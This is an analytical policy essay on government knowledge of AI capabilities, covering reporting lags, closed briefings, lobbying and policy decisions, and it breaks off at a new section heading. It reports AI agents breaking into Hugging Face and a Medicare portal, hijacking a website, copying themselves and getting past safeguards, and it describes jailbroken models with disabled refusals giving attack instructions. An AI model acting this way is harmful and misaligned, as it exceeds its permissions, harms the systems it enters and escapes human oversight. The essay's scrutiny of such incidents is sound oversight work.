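At the House hearing of 4 June, Jack Cable told members that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind the frontier. A month earlier, CAISI had estimated a lag about four times as long. Cable may still have been right about finding software flaws, his own field, because CAISI averaged over a suite of benchmarks and a model can be closer to the frontier at some tasks than at others. But a member who knew of the estimate could have asked him to explain the difference.

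CAISI's numbers also deserve some scrutiny, because the centre chooses the benchmarks and belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants foreign customers to buy American AI. Its earlier study, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. These findings may all be correct, but they suit the department, so someone without the same interest needs to check them.

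Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models for longer, but for two years it published relatively little. Its first technical blog post on its evaluations came out shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By late 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models, but its staff say in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that they had until then "primarily shared" the results within government and with AI companies.

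The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was its first public analysis of the trends across those tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents it as a way to cut through hype and misinformation. Some of the report's evidence must have been nearly two years old when it came out. Any minister who received the results as they came in may have waited only a few weeks for them, but MPs, foreign officials and the public learned of some findings only when the report was published. The institute had reasons for discretion, since companies gave it access voluntarily and details of dangerous abilities can help attackers. As a result, though, Parliament spent two years debating AI without much of the best evidence its own government held.

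When a model completed AISI's simulated network attack in April 2026, the official test was itself the public evidence of the capability, so the lag in the table is necessarily zero. For a testing body, a more useful measure is the time between first getting access to a model and publishing results, but the date of first access is often secret.

A single test has a narrower scope than a synthesis. CAISI could say within weeks how DeepSeek V4 Pro performed on a set of benchmarks, but not how its capabilities would affect employment or whether attackers would gain more than defenders. The International AI Safety Report addressed both questions using evidence from many fields, but could not settle either. Governments need both kinds of document, and quick test reports can supply evidence for later syntheses.

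### The case for being slow

An early report can be wrong, and governments are bad at withdrawing what they have published. The web page for the British government's October 2023 capabilities paper (UK government, 2023) lists one change since publication, an annex added in April 2025. Officials can go on repeating an error from such a paper for years, citing the government as their source.

In the highlights of their October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models could solve over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, compared with about 40% in late 2024. Four months later, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found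 that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These tests lower scores, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

The update had warned about this further down, where it cited an analysis that found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and benchmark problems. Coding ability had certainly improved, so the update was right about the direction of change, but the number it put where busy readers would see it was unreliable.

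Waiting would not have helped much in this case, because a longer review can correct only the errors that somebody discovers before the deadline. The full edition of February 2026 went through the longer review and still charts scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published its audit 20 days after that edition.

The evidence on biological weapons is a better argument for patience. Bengio and colleagues describe one trial in which AI without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect. Hong's trial then found no clear benefit either. An agency that had announced in mid-2025, on the strength of the positive trial, that AI now helps novices build such weapons would have needed to qualify the claim within a year. The International AI Safety Report instead called the evidence mixed,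 which still looks right. (The trials measured different parts of the process, so they may not conflict at all.)

Caution also leads to errors, though these attract less blame. The same edition concluded that AI could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. This was a fair account of the public evidence up to November 2025. By April 2026 a model had completed a whole attack in AISI's simulation, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker. An official who relied on the latest full edition that summer would have been badly prepared.

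The chair's note on o3 is probably the best compromise so far. It came out quickly, separated what OpenAI had reported from what anyone could confirm, and left the reviewed text unchanged. A government could do the same for any assessment by adding a dated page whenever an important result appears and stating on it how sure the authors are. This would make corrections routine and less embarrassing.

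### How far the result depends on the dates

Several rows of the table would change under other reasonable choices of start or end date. The British and American institutes published a joint test of o1 in December 2024, and counting that as the official record shortens the lag for reasoning models from four months to three. Anthropic said it had detected the AI-run intrusion in September 2025, two months before it told the public. Measuring from detection gives a lag of more than four months instead of under three.

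The lag is hardest to measure for coding agents. The October 2025 update describes a gradual change between late 2024 and mid-2025, which gives a lag of four to 11 months. But Gary Marcus told senators about Auto-GPT in May 2023, and if that program counts as the first evidence, the lag is about two and a half years. Auto-GPT was unreliable, so whether it counts depends on how well a program must work to show the capability.

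The date of official recognition is just as uncertain, because a document can name a capability long before any model has it. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* discussed agents in October 2023. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, some experts thought highly capable general-purpose agents might come soon, while others doubted they would ever be possible. The paper called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". If a mention were enough, officials would have recorded capable agents more than a year before they existed, making the lag negative. The table therefore counts only statements that models can already do something or, for biological weapons, that developers could not rule it out.

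Vague wording makes it harder to tell when a capability appeared. In May 2024 Bengio wrote that some models could "write short computer programs", and by January 2025 he had dropped the word "short". Models had improved in between, but readers couldn't tell what length of program the change referred to. A numerical claim, such as a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks, is much easier to date.

Small errors in the dates matter less, because a day makes no difference to a lag of months. The UK government's page gives the capabilities paper's publication date as 25 October 2023, but the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* announced the paper as new on 26 October.

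The choice of capabilities could matter more than any of this. Seven of the eight rows come from one series of documents whose writers follow the field closely, so they are weak evidence about the average ministry. The table also excludes any capability that no official document has recorded, because its lag has not ended, and this makes the average lag look shorter than it should.

A fairer test would choose a few capability thresholds in advance, such as a 50% time horizon of one working week, and name the official documents to watch. The lag would be the time from when METR or another independent tester first published a result above a threshold until one of those documents reported it. METR's current tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, so the delay may come from the tester rather than the official documents.

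## Private briefings by AI companies

An AI company can privately brief officials about a new model before any assessment of it appears, and even before the public hears of the model. Outsiders can't measure how often this happens, because they learn of such briefings only from official readouts, leaks, participants' accounts and lobbying filings.

A readout contains what the host chose to emphasise, and an aide who leaks details of a meeting usually has a motive for doing so. Lobbying filings are more dependable because federal law requires them, but they list only the money involved and the subjects covered, not what anyone said.

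### The chief executives' meetings of May 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and President Biden dropped in. The White House readout listed three subjects: openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate and verify their safety, and protecting them from attackers. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Downing Street's readout, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The Guardian reported that the Prime Minister's office had never before acknowledged an existential risk from AI.

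Altman and Amodei attended both meetings, so the readouts may differ more because of what each government wanted to emphasise than because of what the executives said.

The US and British governments were both speaking differently about AI by the autumn of 2023. The White House's 2022 Blueprint had mostly concerned decisions about jobs, credit and benefits, while Biden's executive order that October named weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. That month Sunak warned that in the most extreme cases, which he thought unlikely, humanity could lose control of AI completely.

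Officials were hearing the same warnings in public, so the timing suggests but doesn't prove that the executives persuaded them. Six days after the Downing Street meeting, hundreds of researchers and executives, including all three of Sunak's guests, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak quoted that statement in his October speech. In March, before either meeting, a British white paper had also mentioned existential risk from AGI, though only in passing.

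Better evidence that the London meeting mattered came in June 2023, when Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models. The promise was concrete enough for Parliament to check later. In May 2024 a Commons committee found that the government's testing institute still could not get access to some developers' models.

### Senator Schumer's forums

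The Senate's AI Insight Forums were much larger. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests over nine sessions between September and December 2023, among them technology executives, academics, investors, union leaders and civil rights groups. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, told the Senate that the first session brought together "a balanced and diverse group", according to Axios (2023).

The guest list for that session was not very balanced. A blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), named 15 of the people expected. Eight ran technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and two, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, used to run them. The other five were one representative each from film studios, a trade union federation and a civil rights coalition, plus a researcher and a campaigner who study the harms of technology. The blog's list was incomplete, so the proportions may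 have been different on the full guest list.

Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* counts 21 guests at the forum on national security. Two came from civil society groups and one from a union, and most of the rest came from technology and defence. The tracker calls this perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums, so it is not a reliable guide to the others. The second forum also had 21 guests, according to VentureBeat. They included Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants light regulation, and Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, so senators at that session almost certainly saw that experts disagreed.

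Accounts of what was said at the forums come mainly from the guests. One attendee told VentureBeat that the second forum was a constructive, bipartisan effort made in good faith. Ryan-Mosely noted that early coverage of the first forum focused on the guests' agreement that AI needs regulation, then interviewed one of them, the researcher Deborah Raji, for a fuller account. A chief executive can easily agree that AI needs regulation, because the disputes are about what the rules should require.

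Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reports that, before the first session, some senators, attendees and policy experts had reservations about the strong technology presence and the private setting. Three years later, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complained in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate had never released a comprehensive record and that outsiders could not assess the executives' claims.

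Critics of private forums are right that these leave no public record comparable to a hearing transcript. The transcript of the May 2023 Senate hearing shows that Altman did not correct a senator's mistake about extinction, but if something similar happened at a private forum, only the people in the room know.

Hickok and Rotenberg are less convincing when they argue that secrecy helped cause the AI bills of those years to fail because the press and public never understood the proposals. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six open hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, and Congress still passed no comprehensive AI law. Schumer will have another chance to choose between closed and open sessions. Senate Democrats re-elected him as leader on 1 December 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and his party takes the majority in January.

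### April and May 2026: briefings and demonstrations

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions on 23 April 2026. A committee aide described the sessions to Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). The companies discussed what their newest models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees and the White House that week. Staff had access to the people who built Claude Mythos within weeks of its announcement, but the aide's summary is too general to show what they learned.

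The event that alarmed members had taken place a day earlier, and the companies did not run it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), which reprints a Politico article, describes a closed session for all House members. Researchers from a counterterrorism centre at the Department of Homeland Security let members type questions into American and foreign models without safeguards. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress, and it answered in under three seconds. The researchers also showed that a model with safeguards refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, but one whose refusal mechanism they had disabled gave step-by-step instructions.

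This was a vivid and accurate lesson about refusals, but it did not show whether the instructions would work, since a model can produce a useless plan as quickly as a good one. Members would also have needed to know how much of this information an attacker could find with a search engine.

The members' reactions suggest that they learned different things. August Pfluger of Texas said that models needed guardrails and that the government should work with industry to keep children safe. Those measures would do little about models that people have already downloaded. Andy Ogles of Tennessee noticed that most of the tools were "readily off the shelf", and said that Congress was "light years behind". His prepared statement for the June hearing included a point about copied models without safeguards, and the demonstration may have helped him see why it mattered.

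The Politico article wrongly says that a Chinese-backed hacking campaign using Claude was the first documented fully automated cyberattack. Anthropic had reported that AI did 80–90% of the work. A member who relied on the article would have thought the technology was more advanced than the public evidence showed.

Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to the committee on 13 May. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Ogles and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, who led the cybersecurity subcommittee and would run the June hearing, missed it, as did Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat. Ramirez's office said her staff would tell her about it. A person who attended said members of both parties asked mostly about keeping America's lead in computing power, and about which federal agencies were using the model.

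The committee usually argues, reasonably, that people talk more freely in closed meetings, where members can admit confusion without worrying about the cameras. Garbarino also held private roundtables with executives, and a spokesperson said the committee had closed them "to allow for more substantive discussions", according to Briefly's *Anthropic meets with House Homeland Security behind closed doors*, which relays an Axios story. The questions reported from 13 May were much like those that members ask in public, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one attendee's summary, which may have left out better questions.

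### After the break-ins

Until July, AI companies mostly went to Congress to explain their models' capabilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, members wanted companies to explain what their models had done.

Altman held closed meetings with lawmakers in late July. The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* reports that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems, he answered, "I mean there could be, yeah". Asked whether the company was looking into it, he said "Thank you" and moved on. The article also cites a CNBC report that Altman had already seen the proposed framework for testing new models, but Semafor reported on 4 August that OpenAI had still not seen its details. Both reports could be true if Altman had seen an early draft, but outsiders who depend on leaks often cannot resolve such discrepancies.

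On 3 August 2026 Ogles and Ramirez asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its models had got past their safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). Their request relied on press reports, so two of the House members most responsible for cybersecurity seem to have known little more about the incident than the press had published.

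In a letter of 9 September, Josh Hawley said that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" of the Hugging Face incident, and he asked 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). He held his "Rogue AI" hearing the day before the answers were due. In October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

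Briefings by outsiders can be just as hard to assess. Geoffrey Hinton, who does not speak for a company, was among the experts at Bernie Sanders' private session on 16 September. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) notes that nobody testified under oath and there is no transcript. Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which relays NBC News.

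Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year" to act (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said that only the last few minutes remained to get meaningful control of agents that had begun to copy themselves. Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell whether a briefer told her that or she misunderstood. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be worth taking seriously, an argument he could make without deciding whether Hinton's estimate was right.

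### What lobbying filings add

Lobbying filings at least show how fast the companies' presence in Washington has grown. The figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
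| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train these models, reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying in the third quarter. According to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Meta alone spent $5.9 million in that quarter, slightly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists at six technology companies early in the year, more than one for every two members of Congress. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million from all clients for AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026)).

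Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter and $37 million since the start of 2024. The companies' own third-quarter filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method from the other two. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it does not explain why the same filings would produce two totals. The watchdog may have included fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately, and so could have counted some money twice.

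The filings show that OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House and several departments about subjects including cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models. Anthropic listed export controls, children's online safety and Trump's order renaming AI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). An official who wanted to understand frontier testing in 2026 was therefore likely to hear from a company with a direct interest in how strict the tests would be.

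Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told the watchdog that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He overstates the case, because some companies have asked for more oversight. Spending is a measure of how often officials hear from a company, not of how accurate the information is.

### Do briefings mislead officials?

Critics say that companies choose what to show and that officials cannot check it. The effect of choosing can be large even when everything on display is real. Suppose a model completes a task in 10% of its attempts, and the company tries n times so that it can present a success:

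P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.9^n

In 20 attempts, the model has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An official who sees only that success cannot distinguish this model from one that succeeds nine times in ten. A company that wanted to make a model look safe could instead show one of the 18 or so failures. A live demonstration like the one on 13 May makes it harder to select results this way, but the company still picks the task. Members could largely solve the problem by bringing their own task and asking to see every attempt.

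The events of summer 2026 offer a test of whether companies leave things out of briefings. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet. A legislator whom OpenAI briefed in late August could have heard an entirely accurate account of the Hugging Face break-in without learning of the earlier one. Altman had said in July that there might be others, which gave attentive listeners some warning, but by late August the company had much more definite information to share.

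The usual defence of these briefings is that only the companies know what their unreleased models can do, and that some of their warnings have proved right. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026. CyberScoop reports that the Pentagon said it was using Mythos to find vulnerabilities. This is hard to dismiss as a favour to Anthropic, because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company and had good reason to belittle its products.

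The company also stood to gain from the warning, because it was shut out of federal contracts. A committee aide said after the May demonstration that the event had reinforced the urgency of getting "the most advanced U.S. models" to federal agencies. A self-serving warning can still be correct, so the company's motive is a reason to test the warning rather than ignore it.

One good warning is too little evidence that the companies' forecasts are accurate. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei's July 2023 forecast that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks is still unproven. Officials will trust the next warning too much if they remember only Mythos, or too little if they remember only GPT-2. They could keep a dated internal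 list of the companies' private forecasts and score them later without making them public.

### Checking what companies claim

Officials who can run their own tests have less need to judge a company's honesty, but national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 thought that the US government mostly could not run such tests. They complained of "chronic underinvestment in test and evaluation" and of having no reliable way to measure what frontier models can do, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Without its own benchmarks, according to the survey report, the government has to take companies' claims "on faith rather than measurement". Respondents also worried that relying on the industry's expertise exposes the government to regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee.

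The survey is strong evidence of how people in and around the government see the problem, but it did not audit any agency. The government can already test some models. CAISI evaluated a Chinese open-weight model in April 2026, and the NSA gained a classified cyber benchmark under Trump's June order. The survey closed on 15 July, before the White House finished the framework for using that benchmark, so the answers about cyberattacks may already be slightly out of date.

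Auditors at the Government Accountability Office covertly tested four chatbots in the spring of 2026, which avoided the problem of selection. They assigned the attack scenarios to the chatbots at random and checked the resulting plans with experts, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). This was a much stronger check than the April demonstration, which left members to judge the answers for themselves. The auditors agreed with Anthropic that they had run too few trials to compare the chatbots with one another.

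Covert tests work only on products available to the public. For a model used only inside a company, the government depends on the company to disclose that the model exists and to grant access to it. Outside evaluators also depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic, for example, redacted the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Somebody would also need to act on better information. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents saw no institutional mechanism for responding to a warning sign of lost control. When asked whether operators could detect an agent that exceeded its limits, stop it and restore safe behaviour, 48% said this depended entirely on how people had set up the system, and 26% thought it was difficult or impossible.

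### The Medicare portal: not being told

In Australia the problem was the lack of a briefing rather than a misleading one. On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

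The government therefore did not know about the Medicare breach for 84 days. OpenAI did not notice it for at least the first 44, and then knew without telling the government for between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. The first period counts against the argument that only companies know what their models can do, because OpenAI could not have briefed anyone on the breach in July even if it had wanted to.

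The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said its model had reached no personal health records, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super sophisticated". But he agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered it if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Even a technically expert minister could not have asked about a breach that neither the government nor its cybersecurity staff had detected.

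Kwon admitted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to establish more facts first, and had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". When members asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is believable, since engineers do report flaws to one another that way. It also means that the people who decided whom to tell had not recognised a break-in at a government agency as a political event.

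The open hearing put more on the record than any of the closed meetings in Washington seem to have done, including dates, reasons and an admission against the company's interest. OpenAI's earlier apology and its wish to regain Australians' trust helped. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The week before the hearing, it said it was spending over $500,000 a day on about 7,000 processors to search its records for more. That is roughly $3 per processor per hour, a plausible commercial price, so the claim passes at least a simple check that any member could have done before the hearing.

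Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one. A reporting duty would shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure, but it would not help a company detect a breach. To detect breaches, OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. Kwon said this had let the company warn New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. The state government knows when it received the warning but cannot verify the 48-hour figure itself, because only OpenAI knows when the alarm went off.

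## Decisions in which a knowledge gap may have mattered

An official can misunderstand AI without doing any harm if they would have made the same decision anyway. A knowledge gap probably changed a decision only if the relevant fact was public at the time, the decision-makers acted as if it were untrue, and they would probably have decided differently if they had known it.

To conclude that a knowledge gap mattered, one must show that the fact was public, that officials assumed otherwise, and that they would have decided differently had they known it. Documents can usually settle the first two points. Nobody can observe the third, so the best substitute is to look at what the same people did after they learned the fact. This test is demanding, because someone who is 80% sure of each point, given the ones before it, should be only about 51% sure (0.8³) that the gap mattered.

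### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. The provider of a program that screens job applicants would have to test and document it, while the provider of a spam filter would have almost no duties. But GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced eleven months earlier, had no single purpose. It could summarise a contract or write simple code, and the draft placed no duties on the company that built such a model.

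The Commission had tried to keep the law up to date by giving itself the power to add new high-risk uses within eight listed areas, such as employment and policing. That power didn't cover the models behind those uses.

GPT-3's abilities were public, so the drafters could have known about what they overlooked. They may well have heard of GPT-3 and thought it unimportant, a common view in early 2021. If so, they made a bad forecast about how soon such models would matter rather than an error of fact.

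Later versions of the Act give some idea of what better-informed drafters would have done. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks between member states, proposed an article on general-purpose systems that left most duties with whoever put them to a high-risk use. The member states' joint position of 6 December 2022 went further and applied some of the high-risk requirements to the systems themselves. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, too late to have shaped that position. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, and the final law of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models, with stricter duties above a compute threshold.

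Some officials had therefore noticed the gap before ChatGPT, but the strongest rules came afterwards. A change of party does not explain the timing well, because the same Commission president and the same elected Parliament were in office from the first draft to the final vote. Interests did affect how strict the rules became. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models, and France and Germany each had a promising company that built them. Those governments were almost certainly aware by then of what the models could do.

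The knowledge gap changed the draft AI Act, but it may not have delayed the EU much. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the law's original date for most high-risk uses. They also gave the EU a regulator to receive reports about such models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face to the Commission's AI Office, and that American state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. OpenAI also told the public, so its report to the AI Office doesn't prove that the Act compelled the disclosure.

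### DeepSeek and the chip controls

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and many news reports said it cost less than $6 million to train. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

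Since October 2022 the United States had banned the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Many commentators took DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that the ban had failed, while officials mostly concluded that it needed to be tighter. At his confirmation hearing that week, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, said that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls.

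The famous cost figure came from a technical report that DeepSeek had published in December on V3, the model from which it made R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out the extra training that turned V3 into R1. For what it did cover, the figure was believable. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual approximation gives:

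C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This averages about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per chip per second over the reported hours, roughly a third of the chip's nominal speed at a standard precision. Large training runs often achieve about that fraction.

DeepSeek also said it had used the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could legally sell to China until the United States closed the loophole in October 2023. R1 could therefore have been built without smuggled chips, although smuggling may have happened too. R1 was also a poor test of the tighter rules, because they had been in force for only 15 months and chips bought earlier last for years. DeepSeek's founder had told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans, not money.

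All of this was public before Nvidia's shares fell, though some officials spoke as if it weren't. Still, knowing it probably wouldn't have changed policy. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The requirement had a sound technical basis, because reasoning models need memory bandwidth to write their long answers, and the H20 had plenty of it. In July the administration said it would allow the sales again. Nvidia's lobbying and the trade talks with Beijing explain the reversal much better than any discovery about R1 in those three months.

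Commercial interests were just as visible in what followed, and none of it had much to do with what officials understood about R1. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, according to the November roundup by Lau and colleagues. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Congress made a new push for stricter controls in November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia and a report that the approved buyers included firms tied to suppliers of China's military. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

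Politicians also used DeepSeek's R1 to support views they already held. *AI in the Everyday* (2025), the transcript of a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on 4 June 2025, shows chairman Richard Hudson citing DeepSeek just before he calls for the "light regulatory touch" that the early internet had. Politicians therefore used the same model to argue for stricter rules on chip sales and looser rules on AI companies. The two positions are compatible, but neither follows from how DeepSeek trained R1.

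### The ten-year bar on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. A clause covering two of its more than 1,000 pages would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

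Information about the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation was publicly available before the vote. The committee's hearing record reprints a letter from the National Conference of State Legislatures dated 13 May, nine days before the vote, and one from the National Association of Attorneys General to Speaker Mike Johnson dated 16 May. It also includes a 15 May article headlined "The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts To Regulate AI".

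If Greene had voted no, the bill would have failed by 214 to 215. Her vote was less decisive than it looks from that count, because two Republicans who supported the bill had missed the vote, and party leaders would have bargained with her beforehand. They might have persuaded her or dropped the clause.

This seems to meet all three conditions better than any other case, but Greene lacked knowledge of the bill rather than of AI. She added that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, which was a sensible point about the technology. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, admitted that spring that he had voted for the same bill without knowing about a clause on judges' power to punish contempt of court. Knowing more about how AI works would not have prevented either mistake. The most likely cause of both was procedure, since the leaders had put dozens of subjects into one very long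 bill and rushed it to a vote.

Knowledge of AI matters more for the clause's supporters. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had estimated that March, the measured horizon would double about 17 times in ten years, growing more than 100,000-fold. Few trends last that long, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how little anyone could know about the systems that states would be unable to regulate. Even in the three years from March 2023 to March 2026, the horizon rose at least 270-fold.

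Supporters of the clause may have understood this. Someone who expects fast progress and fears that 50 sets of rules will slow it down has a reason to want a long ban. Supporters' behaviour after the clause failed fits this reading. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the clause, voted to remove it. The administration then tried an executive order in December and proposed legislation in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

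The White House also opposed a Utah bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter, and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Officials who kept opposing state laws through a year of new evidence were probably acting on a settled belief about regulation.

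Industry's main argument doesn't depend on what AI can do either. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. It attributed about $561 billion of that to extra tax revenue, assuming that companies would adopt AI faster.

The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, would have blocked state laws on the development of models for three years, down from the ten proposed earlier. Its drafters may have learned that ten years was too long for this technology, or they may only have thought a shorter ban was more likely to pass. Fiefia, who signed a letter against the draft with 202 other state legislators, still thought three years was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead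 on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in and the FRONTIER Act

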